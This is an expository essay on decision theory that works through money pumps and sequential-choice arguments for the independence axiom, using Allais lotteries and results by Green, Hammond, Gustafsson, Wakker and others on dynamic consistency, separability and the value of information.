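Suppose the agent owns L2. Assume its utility for money is linear around and below $1M, including small debts, so each dollar in that range is worth a millionth of a unit. A trader offers to swap L2 for L1 for a fee of $5,000. The swap would leave the agent with $995,000 for sure, which it values at 0.995, while it values L2 at only 0.9901. It accepts, and would have paid anything up to $9,900.

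The ticket is then drawn. If it is between 12 and 100, the trader pays out the million and trading ends. If E happens, he offers to replace the sure million with B for another $5,000. The agent accepts again, because it values B at about 1.65 even after both fees and the money it holds at 0.995.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping L2 | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
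| Accepting both offers | −$10,000 | $4,990,000 | $995,000 |
| Loss | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The agent started with L2, and on every ticket it ends up with at least $5,000 less than L2 would have given it. The trader takes no risk, because he covers each payment with what L2 pays on the same ticket. He also knows no more than the agent, since both learn at the same time whether E has happened.

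An agent that chooses naively can know about both offers and still lose. At the start, it values keeping L2 at 0.9901, swapping once and then keeping the million at 0.995, and swapping twice at about 0.985, so it plans to swap once. If E happens, it swaps again and carries out the plan it had ranked last.

The loss can also occur without any fees. In Briggs's version of the tree, the agent can start by taking L2 with a small bonus on every ticket. It declines because it plans to end up with L1, but after E it takes B and ends up with L2 and no bonus. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, makes the general point that preferences that violate the principle can lead someone to adopt a strategy that does worse in every possible state than another available strategy.

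Some people with Allais preferences may prefer A, the sure million, to B. Such a person keeps to the plan in this tree, but in the tree where tickets 12–100 pay nothing, he plans to take B and then takes A. Lotito works through both trees and concludes that the plan fails in one of them, whichever of A and B the person prefers.

*The Allais Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this second pattern into a money pump that can take two cents from a player. A switch determines which of two prizes he can win if a die roll leaves him in the game. Before the roll, when winning is unlikely either way, he pays a penny to set the switch to the larger but less certain prize. If the roll leaves him in the game, he pays another penny to set it back. If the roll eliminates him, he has spent the first penny for nothing.

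### What the trader relies on

The agent has to strictly prefer L1 to L2, by a large enough margin to cover a fee. Here the margin is $9,900, so a trader who asked for $10,000 would make no sale. According to Gustafsson, the trader can still exploit an agent who cares only about whole dollars and whose margin is less than a dollar, by charging a dollar with some small probability instead of a few cents for certain. The trader then makes money only some of the time but still risks nothing.

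The second trade also requires separability. After E, the agent must value A and B as if the choice between them were new, ignoring the million it would have received on tickets 12–100 because that can no longer happen. If it kept counting the missed branch at its original probability, it would still be comparing L1 with L2, and it would keep the million. The economist Mark Machina objected that such arguments therefore assume, for choices over time, much the same separability that people who reject expected utility have already rejected. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes the objection and calls it "quite compelling".

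A corresponding assumption about the start, called reduction, is that the agent values each plan by its overall probabilities. If the agent instead worked out what A and B would be worth to it after E, and used those values in the earlier calculation, it would favour B from the start.

Finally, the sure loss requires that the agent not act on a forecast of its own behaviour. An agent that did would see that the first swap leads to the second, and would keep L2 rather than pay to get it back. So these two offers guarantee a loss only for an agent without foresight, and they don't show that every agent who violates independence will lose money. The reversal of the plan, however, doesn't depend on a trader.

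### Raiffa's urn and his coin

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, presented the reversal without a trader in his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis*. In Lotito's account, someone will draw a ball at 9:00 from an urn holding 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the person wins a prize Q. If it is white, he must choose between A and B at 9:05. At 8:55 he announces which of the two he would choose.

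Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball would depend on what Q was, and whether the announcement at 8:55 would differ from the choice at 9:05. Most people are inclined to answer no to both questions. Then the announcement at 8:55 cannot depend on Q either. If Q is a million, announcing A amounts to choosing L1 and announcing B to choosing L2. If Q is nothing, announcing A amounts to choosing L3 and announcing B to choosing L4. A person who answers no to both questions must therefore choose L1 with L3, or L2 with L4, and cannot have the Allais preferences.

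This proves that three things conflict, but not which one to give up. The agent that squares probabilities gives up the match between its announcement at 8:55 and its choice at 9:05. After a white ball it takes B whatever Q is, but if Q is a million it announces A. Someone who thinks that a lost chance of a million should still affect the choice at 9:05 can answer yes to the first question instead. Raiffa's urn is useful mainly because people have to say which answer they reject, and rejecting either one feels more awkward than choosing L1 and L4 from a table.

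The same book has an argument that does involve paying. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives it a general form, which we can apply to the Allais lotteries. Suppose we toss a fair coin, and the agent chooses between L1 and L2 on heads and between L3 and L4 on tails. L1 and L4 each cost $5,000, while L2 and L3 are free. The agent that squares probabilities pays whichever way the coin lands, because after the fee L1 is worth 0.995 and L2 is worth 0.9901, while L4 is worth about 0.015 and L3 is worth 0.0121.

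Now compare the two plans as they look before the toss:

| Plan | 45% chance | 50% chance | 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 on heads, L3 on tails | $0 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| L1 on heads, L4 on tails, with the fee | −$5,000 | $995,000 | $4,995,000 |

Apart from the fee, the plans give the same chances of the same prizes. So the agent must prefer not to pay before the toss, but will pay after it, whichever way the coin lands. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent ranks A and B, so it also applies to an agent that satisfies the strict versions of independence because it is indifferent between them.

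Still, this is not a money pump, because the agent that paid has bought a worse distribution of prizes but ends up with more money on some tickets. On heads and ticket 1, for example, it has $995,000, and L2 would have given it nothing. Gustafsson notes that neither Raiffa's case in the book nor an earlier one from 1961 produces a loss in every state. In the 1961 case, a comment on Ellsberg's urn, Raiffa used a coin to show that two packages of bets are equivalent, so the person loses nothing by taking either.

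### Green's theorem

The economist Jerry Green proved how far the loss extends beyond the Allais example. In *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (1987), he writes that people often claimed that anyone who violates independence could be led to "make book against himself", but that apparently nobody had set this out in writing. He imagines an outsider who knows the agent's preferences. The outsider can run a lottery in stages and, at each stage, offer to swap what remains of it for something else. The agent accepts whenever it likes the replacement at least as well. Green assumes that the agent prefers better chances of more money and has continuous preferences, and that reduction holds.

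If the agent satisfies independence, no sequence of accepted offers can leave it with a lottery that is plainly worse than its original one, meaning less likely to reach some amounts of money and no more likely to reach any other amount. This is because such an agent is dynamically consistent, so by its preferences at the start, the final lottery is at least as good as the original.

Green then proves a converse. If independence fails, there are lotteries F and G between which the agent is indifferent, yet it prefers a mixture of G with some third lottery H to the same mixture of F with H. Suppose the agent starts with the mixture containing F. The outsider offers to replace F with G and takes a small amount off every prize. The agent accepts because its preference between the mixtures is strict. If the chance event then leads to the branch with G, the outsider offers F back, also with slightly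 reduced prizes. The agent accepts again because G has already lost a little value. It finishes with its original lottery, less some money, in every state. In the Allais case, F corresponds to B and G to the sure million, although the agent that squares probabilities strictly prefers B and so accepts the second offer even more readily.

To be sure of a gain, the trader must see how the agent's original lottery turns out. In the Allais pump, he can promise L2's payments because he collects them on the same ticket. If he had to use a separate urn with the same odds, he might owe $5M when the agent's ticket had paid him nothing. The agent would still end up with worse chances than it started with, and a trader who dealt with many such agents could expect to profit on average, but he could not be sure of gaining from each one.

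### Starting from a sure sum

Green's theorem guarantees that an outsider can lead the agent from some starting lottery to a plainly worse result, but for many agents that lottery has to be risky. Green proves that an outsider can do this from a sure sum only if the agent's preferences are not *quasi-convex*. Preferences are quasi-convex when no mixture of two lotteries is better than both.

An agent that exaggerates small chances can fail this condition. Suppose its utility is equal to money, but it replaces each probability by its square root, so that a quarter chance counts as a half. It then values $500,000 for sure and a quarter chance of $1M equally, at $500,000. A coin toss between them gives at least $500,000 with probability 5/8 and $1M with probability 1/8, and the agent values this toss at about $572,000. If it starts with a sure $570,000, it will pay it all for the toss. On heads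 it gets $500,000. On tails it gets the quarter chance, which it will sell back for $501,000. Either way it loses at least $69,000.

No such scheme works on the agent that squares probabilities. For that agent, a mixture of two lotteries is never worth more than the average of their values, so its preferences are quasi-convex. If it starts with a sure sum and accepts only replacements it likes at least as well, then at each stage at least one branch must be as good as what it gave up. Those branches always leave it some chance of ending with no less than it started with. The trader could exploit this agent only because the agent already owned a risky lottery, L2.

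Green concludes that his results make a strong case for quasi-convexity and only a qualified one for independence. The argument doesn't apply to quasi-convex preferences that violate independence unless there is reason to think that people actually hold the lotteries from which a trader could exploit them. This exception is narrower than it may seem, because anyone with a house, a job or a pension holds some risk, but a trader can exploit only some risks. For example, the two offers that cost the agent at least $5,000 when it starts with L2 earn the trader nothing when the agent starts with L4, because the agent won't pay to replace L4 with L3.

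## Why consistent sequential choice seems to require independence

The trader's two offers worked because the agent that squares probabilities valued A and B afresh after the draw and then dropped its plan. No agent with the Allais preferences can always carry out its plans if it values its options afresh at every choice point and values plans by their overall probabilities. The proof takes four lines and doesn't involve a trader or money.

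### The derivation

In a small decision tree, an agent chooses between lotteries A and B. In a larger tree, a chance point comes first, leading to the same choice with probability p and to C with probability 1 − p. Suppose the agent prefers A to B in the small tree.

1. By separability, it also prefers A to B when it reaches that choice in the large tree, because the same things can still happen from there.
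2. By dynamic consistency, it prefers the plan "take A" at the start. If it had liked "take B" at least as well, it would still like B at least as well on reaching the choice.
3. By reduction, it ranks the two plans as it ranks the one-stage lotteries with the same overall probabilities, which are ApC and BpC.
4. So it prefers ApC to BpC.

The argument applies to any A, B and C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, so its conclusion is the strong version of the independence axiom.

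The strong version of independence requires a form of dynamic consistency that covers ties. Suppose we require only that the agent still prefers later any plan it strictly preferred at the start. If it later prefers A, then it did not strictly prefer "take B" at the start, but it may have been indifferent, so we get only the weak version. For example, suppose the agent that judges lotteries by their worst outcome gets nothing if a coin lands tails and may choose between $10 and $5 if it lands heads. Before the toss it is indifferent between the two plans, because the worst outcome of each is nothing, but after heads it prefers the $10. It never abandons a plan it strictly preferred, yet it violates strong independence.

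Separability also has a weak form, which rules out only reversals of preference. Under this form, the agent could become indifferent between A and B on reaching the choice, and again only weak independence would follow. Reduction has to preserve the ranking of the plans, including ties. The second line also assumes that the agent can compare the two plans. An agent with incomplete preferences might neither prefer one plan nor be indifferent between them at the start, and still prefer A later.

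Conversely, an agent that maximises expected utility and conditionalises satisfies all three premises. The calculation for the Allais tree, where the two plans differed by 0.11 times the difference between A and B, works for every tree. If the agent reaches a choice point with probability q, its new probabilities are the old ones divided by q. So, as long as q is positive, a change that improves its prospects at that point improves the whole plan by q times as much, and the agent ranks its options the same way in advance as it does at that point. Siniscalchi (2011) adds the condition that the agent's attitudes to risk stay the same.

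### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond had studied changing tastes without risk before he turned to independence. He told Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, that while travelling to a conference in Caen in 1980 he suddenly realised that the same idea, applied to decision trees with chance nodes, would imply the independence axiom. The full theorem appeared in 1988.

Hammond does not begin with preferences. He begins with a rule that marks one or more moves as acceptable at every choice point. For any tree T, let F(T) be the set of lotteries that the agent could obtain by following one plan or another, and let Φ(T) be the set of lotteries it may end up with if it makes only acceptable moves. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the axioms roughly as follows:

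- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree with outcomes from a given set, provided that every branch at a chance point has a positive probability.
- Consistency: the acceptable moves at a choice point are the same in the full tree as in the tree that begins at that point.
- Consequentialism: there is a single choice function, Ch, such that Φ(T) = Ch(F(T)) in every tree. If two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both, however the branches are arranged.

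Behaviour satisfies these axioms if and only if it maximises a complete and transitive preference ordering that obeys independence.

Independence follows much as before. Suppose that Ch selects only A from the pair A and B. By consistency, A is the only acceptable move when the agent reaches this choice in the large tree, so the agent's behaviour in that tree yields ApC. The large tree offers the lotteries ApC and BpC, so Ch must select only ApC from that pair.

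The ordering comes from trees without chance points. Recall the professor who prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. We can offer him the same three contracts in three ways:

- He takes the assistant professorship now or chooses later between the other two. Later he would take the full professorship, so he never ends up as an associate professor.
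- He takes the associate professorship now or chooses later between the other two. Later he would take the assistant professorship, so he never ends up as a full professor.
- He takes the full professorship now or chooses later between the other two. Later he would take the associate professorship, so he never ends up as an assistant professor.

Since all three trees offer the same contracts, consequentialism requires the same result in each. But each tree excludes a different contract, so no contract is left. The professor therefore cannot satisfy the axioms, even if nobody charges him for anything. Hammond told Mongin that he had wanted a better argument for transitivity than the money pump, which usually leaves out the possibility that an agent becomes less willing to pay as it gets poorer.

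The three axioms alone do not imply expected utility. Imagine someone who chooses the lottery with the lowest probability of death and considers expected money only to break ties. This person has a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence, and so can behave consistently in every finite tree. But no utility function represents the ordering, because any finite utility for death would make a small enough risk of it worth taking for an extra dollar. Hammond excludes such cases by requiring acceptable behaviour to vary continuously with the probabilities at the chance points. With this requirement added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

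Without Hammond's ban on zero probabilities, the theorem would absurdly require the agent to be indifferent between all lotteries. Suppose that the agent reaches the choice between A and B with probability 0. The plan to choose A and the plan to choose B then both lead to C for certain. In the interview, Hammond explains that consequentialism allows a plan exactly when its consequences are acceptable, so the agent may follow either plan. By consistency, A and B are then both acceptable in the small tree as well. The same argument applies to any two lotteries A and B.

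A single decision maker can avoid the problem by deleting impossible branches, but a game theorist needs those branches, because testing an equilibrium means asking how players would respond to a move that nobody was supposed to make. Hammond therefore replaces the zero probabilities with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, and derives independence again.

### Avoiding predictable regret

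Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recasts the theorem in terms of regret. He uses "regret" to mean a mistake that the agent could have recognised in advance, not bad luck or a painful feeling. His model is an example Savage gave when explaining why he changed his mind about the Allais lotteries. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he reflects that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

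In this version, the agent starts with a family of relations that compare lotteries in pairs, one relation for each event it might learn about. Each relation determines which of two lotteries the agent would regret getting when it could have had the other. Hammond calls the family *prerational* if some way of behaving avoids regrettable results at every point of every finite tree, still without zero probabilities. He proves that a family is prerational exactly when each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the relations for different events together satisfy a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

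In the tree where tickets 12–100 pay $1M, the agent that squares probabilities must go against either its initial or its later preference after a low ticket. If it takes B, it ends up with L2, although it could have had something it ranked higher at the start. If it takes A, it gives up B, which it now prefers.

However, the agent would regret taking A only if she compared A and B afresh, without taking the missed million into account. Hammond contrasts his approach with that of the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. A person who works through the tree and stands by her Allais preferences is rational by Gilboa's test but fails Hammond's, which does not depend on what she thinks of the analysis. The 2022 theorem makes clearer what is supposed to be bad about violating independence, but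 separability still has to be defended.

### Different meanings of consequentialism

Hammond's axioms don't match the premises of the four-line derivation one for one, even where the names are similar. His consistency axiom is about what the agent does at a choice point, not whether it had planned to do it. Hammond points out that even a naive agent satisfies this axiom, although such an agent usually departs from its plans. The axiom is therefore closer to separability than to dynamic consistency. The requirement to keep to a plan comes from his consequentialism axiom, under which the agent's successive moves must produce what it would have selected from all the available lotteries at once. That axiom also assumes reduction, because it describes each plan only by its lottery.

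Moral philosophers use "consequentialism" for the view that the rightness of an act depends on the value of its consequences. Hammond intended his axiom to express a similar idea, Kenneth Arrow's claim that we should judge an act by its consequences. But many later economists use the word more narrowly. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) calls an agent consequentialist if it makes the same choice at a final choice point whichever tree contains it. This condition is separability. An agent that fails it may still care only about outcomes, but it lets outcomes it can no longer reach affect its choice.

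Edi Karni and David Schmeidler used the narrower meaning in 1991, when they derived independence for lotteries played in stages from consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction. Their result is the closest in form to the derivation above. The philosopher Edward McClennen used four conditions:

- Simple reduction: when the agent chooses once, at the outset, it judges plans by their lotteries.
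- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: the same plans are acceptable whether the agent chooses once at the outset or move by move.
- Dynamic consistency: a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at the choice points it leads to.
- Separability: the agent chooses at a later point as it would if the tree had begun there.

McClennen (1990), in *Consequentialist constructions*, argues that Hammond's principle commits him to simple reduction and, when applied at the first choice point, to the coincidence condition. Splitting reduction into these two conditions allows for someone who judges plans by their lotteries in a one-off choice but thinks the order of events matters when choices are made in sequence.

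Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, shows that the requirements on choice over time that support independence differ from those that support the existence of an ordering. Hammond and Zank later adopted Cubitt's division of these requirements into dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. They derive all three from a single consequentialist hypothesis, provided that it applies to the remainder of a decision tree as well as to the whole tree. Critics of expected utility dispute this proviso.

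### Doubts about separability

Separability is attractive because it lets an agent ignore what can no longer happen. Gustafsson's money pumps also rely on it. Machina objects that separability assumes over time what critics of independence reject within a single lottery. His objection applies especially to Hammond's theorem, which uses one choice function for every tree, including trees that begin partway through another. The agent therefore cannot treat a choice between A and B after missing out on a million differently from the same choice on its own.

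*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a theorem, from an internet forum, that shows how much can depend on this assumption. A leader must appoint a successor without knowing which set of lotteries the successor will have to choose from. The theorem assumes nothing about the leader's preferences except that the leader's choices depend only on the list of lotteries on offer. If the leader always brings about the result of appointing someone who would act as the leader would, the leader must maximise expected utility. The proof relies on pairs of situations in which the leader has the same list of lotteries but would have to choose differently. A leader who could also consider how the lotteries had come about could tell the situations apart, and there would be no contradiction.

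One can reply that if a missed million matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a plain-language summary that Hammond called very good, presents this as part of the 1988 theory, in which regret, sunk costs and the process of deciding count as consequences if they ought to affect the decision. This protects consequentialism but makes the unrestricted domain harder to defend. If "nothing after turning down a million" is an outcome, the theorem covers trees in which the agent gets this outcome without ever having had a million to turn down. Such trees make no sense, and excluding them leaves fewer for the proof to use as outcomes include more history.

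Hammond gave Mongin two replies to people who treat the rest of a decision tree differently from a new tree. First, he asks why people who do this when there is risk would not also do it when there is none, which would lose them his argument for having a preference ordering at all. Cubitt's result weakens this reply, because a critic may be able to reject a requirement that supports independence and keep those that support the ordering. Hammond's second reply, which is harder to answer, is that anyone facing a decision would have to ask what had preceded it, including any past resolutions. Every real decision comes partway through a life, so a critic needs some account of how far back to look.

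Gul and Lantto accept Machina's objection and propose a weaker consistency requirement. Suppose that chance brings the agent to a choice point where one of its best original options is still available and there are no new options. The agent should then still find that original option acceptable.

The agent that squares probabilities fails even this condition if it keeps to its best plans. It values a sure million and a 71% chance of $5M equally, at 1. Suppose it can take the million immediately or toss a coin. On tails it gets the 71% chance, and on heads it may choose between that chance and the million. The coin toss is worth 1 if the agent plans to take the 71% chance on heads, but only about 0.85 if it plans to take the million. So if it tosses the coin and keeps to its best plan, it must refuse the million on heads, even though taking the million was one of its best options at the start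 and is still possible.

Gul and Lantto prove that an agent satisfies their condition exactly when its preferences satisfy *betweenness*, which means that if it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. They assume that the agent ranks plans by a continuous preference over lotteries and prefers better chances of more money. Betweenness also follows from a requirement about simplicity. Under this requirement, if one best plan is to drive when it rains and cycle when it is sunny, and another is to take the bus when it rains and walk when it is sunny, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the choices that conflict with expected utility. But someone who rejects full separability may still have to give up some of the preferences that separability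 excludes, including those of the agent that squares probabilities.

### Doubts about the other premises

Hammond calls his consistency axiom "almost tautological", since earlier plans no longer determine what an agent does once it reaches a choice point. But even naive agents satisfy this axiom, so his defence gives no reason to think that an agent's earlier and later rankings of plans must agree. A sophisticated chooser accepts that they may not. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formalisation removes its conflict with alternatives to expected utility.

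Reduction appeals to anyone who thinks that only final outcomes and their probabilities matter. It is less obvious when the stages are far apart, since people may care how long they have to live with uncertainty. An agent can also give up reduction by evaluating earlier choices using the value it will place on each later one.

The axioms also require the agent always to find something acceptable. In the discussion below Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem shows only that we can represent behaviour by a complete ranking, not that a person needs such a ranking when deliberating. Someone who finds either of two options acceptable may consider them equally good, or may be unable to compare them and just pick one. He is right about a single pair, but the axioms restrict picking across several pairs. Suppose a woman cannot compare a career in law with one in music, and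 still could not if law paid an extra $1,000 a year. She would accept either career, whether or not law paid the extra money, yet she prefers law with the money to law without it. No complete and transitive ranking produces this pattern, so her choices must violate one of Hammond's axioms in some tree.

Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, concedes that such arguments don't really justify expected utility maximisation with subjective probabilities. In his view they show that its critics should go beyond one-shot choices and explain how to decide in trees. The main answers give up different things, and they lead the agent that squares probabilities to different results when tickets 12–100 pay $1M:

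| Remedy | What it gives up | Result in the tree with L1 and L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated choice | Dynamic consistency, and with it the plan that looks best at the start | L2, because the agent foresees that it will take B |
| Resolute choice | Separability of choices: an earlier plan affects what the agent does | L1, because the agent takes A as planned |
| Counting past risks | Separability of preferences: missed branches affect what the agent wants | L1, because the agent still prefers A after a low ticket |
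| Valuing stages separately | Reduction | L2, because the agent favours B from the start |
| Adopting expected utility, with the same utilities | The Allais preferences | L2, because the agent prefers B at both points |

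## Sophisticated choice: planning around one's later preferences

Before the draw, the agent that squares probabilities plans to keep the sure million if the ticket is low, but after seeing a low ticket it prefers to give the million up. Sophisticated choice doesn't change either preference. The agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best option now, given that prediction. Strotz called this strategy *consistent planning* and defined it as picking, at every choice point, "the best plan among those that he will actually follow" (quoted in Siniscalchi 2011, *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*).

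The agent predicts its choices by backward induction, working out its last choice first. This lets it escape the trader's two offers, because it foresees that it would pay for B after a low ticket and so keeps L2 instead of paying for L1. Ulysses tied to the mast and the potential addict who never starts also give up the plan they like best, because they know they would not carry it out.

### Paying to remove an offer

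Suppose the agent owns L1, a sure million, and knows that if E happens, someone will offer to exchange the million for B at no charge. It could refuse, but it foresees that it will accept, so doing nothing now amounts to holding L2, which is worth 0.9901. If it can pay a fee to have the offer cancelled, it will keep a sure million less the fee, so it will pay any fee below $9,900.

If the fee is $9,000, the agent ends up with $991,000 on every ticket. It would have had $1,000,000 on every ticket if it had paid nothing and declined the swap. The agent accepts this sure loss knowing what will happen.

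The agent might not believe a trader who only threatened to make the offer, since carrying out the threat would cost the trader about $3.5M on average. But the swap could instead be a clause in the lottery's rules that the organiser will remove for a fee. The agent's payment may also depend on the draw. Siniscalchi uses an Allais tree in which the agent can settle beforehand for a safe option that pays $900,000 on tickets 1–11 and $1M on the others. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the agent that squares probabilities would reject this option, but would accept it if tickets 1–11 paid anything above about $952,400. It would therefore give up as much as $47,600 on a low ticket to avoid facing the choice between A and B.

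Foresight therefore does not make an agent immune to exploitation, although people often say it does. It protects the agent from a series of trades that undo each other, but exposes it to a single payment at the start. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the sophisticated chooser immune to money pumps because such a chooser never forms a plan that it will later abandon. That reason is correct, but the post also admits that the chosen plan may be a dominated one, which is enough for a trader to exploit the agent.

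The professor with cyclic preferences is in the same position. Foresight protected him from the dean's three swaps, but it does not protect him from a different series of offers that Gustafsson describes. The dean first asks for $20 to leave him in the full professorship. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. He would accept the last offer because the assistant post has a higher salary. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post for its prestige. This makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. He prefers the former, so he pays.

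If adding a penny doesn't change the preferences of the agent in Gustafsson's example, Gustafsson can extend the series until that agent pays more than a million dollars. The agent that squares probabilities is safer in this respect. A trader who announces ten successive threats can't collect ten fees of $9,000 from it, because it adds up the charges it foresees and pays only if the total is less than about $9,900.

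### The general pump against violations of independence

The same payment can arise for any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers YpC to XpC, whether or not the agent squares probabilities. These preferences violate even the weak version of independence. (In the example, X is the draw, Y is the sure million, C is another sure million and p is 0.11.) In *Orderly Decision Theory*, Gustafsson credits the following tree to several works, including Hammond (1988).

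1. The agent starts with YpC. A trader offers to leave it alone in return for a small fee, taken from whatever it wins.
2. If the agent refuses and the chance event leads to Y, the trader will offer X in exchange.
3. The agent would accept X at that point, since it prefers X to Y. So refusing to pay amounts to choosing XpC.
4. The agent strictly prefers YpC to XpC, so for a small enough fee it also prefers YpC less the fee. It pays.

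In every state the agent has less than if it had refused both offers. The argument's main advantage over the four-line derivation of independence is that it does not assume dynamic consistency, so it cannot be answered by saying that rational people may change their plans. It still assumes separability, so that the agent takes X when the time comes, and reduction, so that the agent values the refusal as XpC. Because paying ends the series, the agent has to trust its later choices only at points it could reach without having made an irrational move, which avoids a common worry about backward induction.

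An agent that violates only the strong version of independence prefers X to Y but is indifferent between XpC and YpC. Gustafsson turns this case into the previous one by reducing X slightly, to X⁻, so that the agent still prefers it to Y. If the agent dislikes a reduction in one branch of a lottery, it prefers XpC to X⁻pC, and by transitivity it prefers YpC to X⁻pC. It then prefers X⁻ to Y but YpC to X⁻pC, so the trader can proceed as before. The argument fails against an agent that looks only at the worst outcome. If tails pays nothing, that agent doesn't mind whether heads pays $10 or $9, so it doesn't prefer XpC to X⁻pC. Few defenders of the Allais preferences would want to accept this indifference, and Buchak's theory rules it out.

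That leaves people with Allais preferences who are exactly indifferent between A and B. In the earlier coin toss, the agent holds L2 on heads and L3 on tails, and will pay $5,000 for L1 or for L4, whichever way the coin lands. Gustafsson turns this into a money pump by having the trader offer, before the toss, to refrain from making either of the later offers in exchange for $2,500.

The agent foresees that unless it pays $2,500, it will pay $5,000 whatever happens. Either way, it will have the same chances of the same prizes as it already has, so paying $2,500 is better. It therefore pays the $2,500, and for every combination of coin and ticket it has $2,500 less than if it had refused everything. This reasoning does not depend on how it ranks A and B. Comparing the two fees requires only the principle that an agent should not prefer the same chances of worse prizes, and Buchak accepts a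 stronger principle.

### Good's theorem

An agent can also be better off, by its own lights, for not learning something. This never happens to an agent that maximises expected utility, under conditions that the statistician I. J. Good stated in 1967. Suppose the agent has to choose one of the acts A₁, …, Aₙ. It can choose now, or it can first learn, at no cost, which of the results e₁, …, eₘ an experiment has had. If it chooses now, the best it can do is

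max over j of [P(e₁)·EU(Aⱼ given e₁) + … + P(eₘ)·EU(Aⱼ given eₘ)].

If it learns the result first and revises its probabilities by conditionalisation, it can expect

P(e₁)·[max over j of EU(Aⱼ given e₁)] + … + P(eₘ)·[max over j of EU(Aⱼ given eₘ)].

The expected utility of choosing after seeing the result is never lower than that of choosing now. Let A* be the act that is best now. A* is still available after each result, so the agent chooses something at least as good as A* given that result. Averaging over the results therefore gives at least the present expected utility of A*. Choosing later has strictly higher expected utility if some result with positive probability would make a different act better than A*.

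For example, an expected utility maximiser with utilities 0, 1 and 2 chooses L2 over L1, which gives it an expected utility of 1.09. If it can first learn whether ticket 1 has been drawn, it chooses L1 if so and L2 otherwise. It then never ends up with nothing, and its expected utility rises to 1.10.

Others had reached the same result before Good. Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), published sixty years after his death, contains a proof that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves credits Savage as well as Good and extends the theorem to agents who become more or less confident of something without becoming certain of it.

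The theorem holds only if the information is free, including in effort and peace of mind, and acquiring it does not affect how the acts turn out. For example, someone deciding which of two detective films to watch can easily end up worse off by learning the endings. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails under several plausible decision theories when the agent has no precise probabilities.

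### Refusing free information

Suppose the agent that squares probabilities chooses between L1 and L2 before the draw. It chooses L1, worth 1. Now suppose someone offers to tell it, before it chooses, whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If the ticket is higher, both lotteries pay a million, so the choice makes no difference. If the ticket is low, the agent will choose L2. Accepting the information therefore gives it L2, worth 0.9901, so it declines, and it would pay up to $9,900 not to be told.

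Good's proof fails at the averaging step because the agent does not value a lottery beforehand at the average of the values it will have once it knows whether the ticket is low or high. Given a low ticket, it values the draw at 1.65 and the million at 1, and given a high ticket it values the lotteries equally, so an average of these values would favour L2.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that this happens to everyone who violates independence. Suppose again that someone prefers X to Y but YpC to XpC. Before choosing between the two mixtures, she can find out for free whether the chance event will lead to C. If she finds out, she will choose X whenever the choice matters and so end up with XpC. If she doesn't, she can choose YpC, which she prefers, so she turns down the information. A person who never turns down free information must therefore satisfy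 independence. Wakker assumes that the person can compare all lotteries and has transitive preferences.

Wakker says the argument assumes only that the decision maker will later choose what she then prefers and that she can foresee this, not that she is dynamically consistent. She need not approve of the later choice in advance, and in fact she doesn't. Wakker also considers people who avoid information because they want to escape responsibility, fear bad news or dislike the effort of taking it in. He thinks a model should include such motives explicitly, so that they don't count against the principle. The same goes for people who welcome information because it leaves them with less to analyse. He concedes that these answers can make the argument look circular, since one can explain away any apparent exception by saying the information was not quite free.

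The agent welcomes some information. If it could learn whether ticket 1 had been drawn, it would take the million in that case and L2 otherwise, and it values this combination at 1.01, which is more than it values L1. Learning the exact ticket number could not hurt it either, since it would take the larger prize. Only partial information, which leaves some risk, can make it worse off by its own standards.

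Buchak has argued that refusing the information need not be unreasonable, because evidence can mislead someone into an act that turns out worse than the one he would otherwise have chosen. If the agent hears that the ticket is low, and it is ticket 1, the agent ends up a million dollars worse off. An expected utility maximizer weights this loss and the larger gain on tickets 2–11 by their exact probabilities, but someone who gives more weight to the worst outcomes may find the risk too great. A critic of Wakker can also reverse his argument. If there are good reasons to pay for certainty in the Allais case, they also support refusing the information, so an argument from the value of information will persuade only people who are surer of that value than of their Allais preferences.

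Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, calls Wakker's defence ingenious but notes that Wakker makes it for a formal set-up in which every probability distribution over the given prizes is a lottery and all lotteries are comparable. These assumptions are harder to accept if the prizes include facts such as "nothing, after hearing that a million was there for the taking", because such a prize can occur only in some lotteries.

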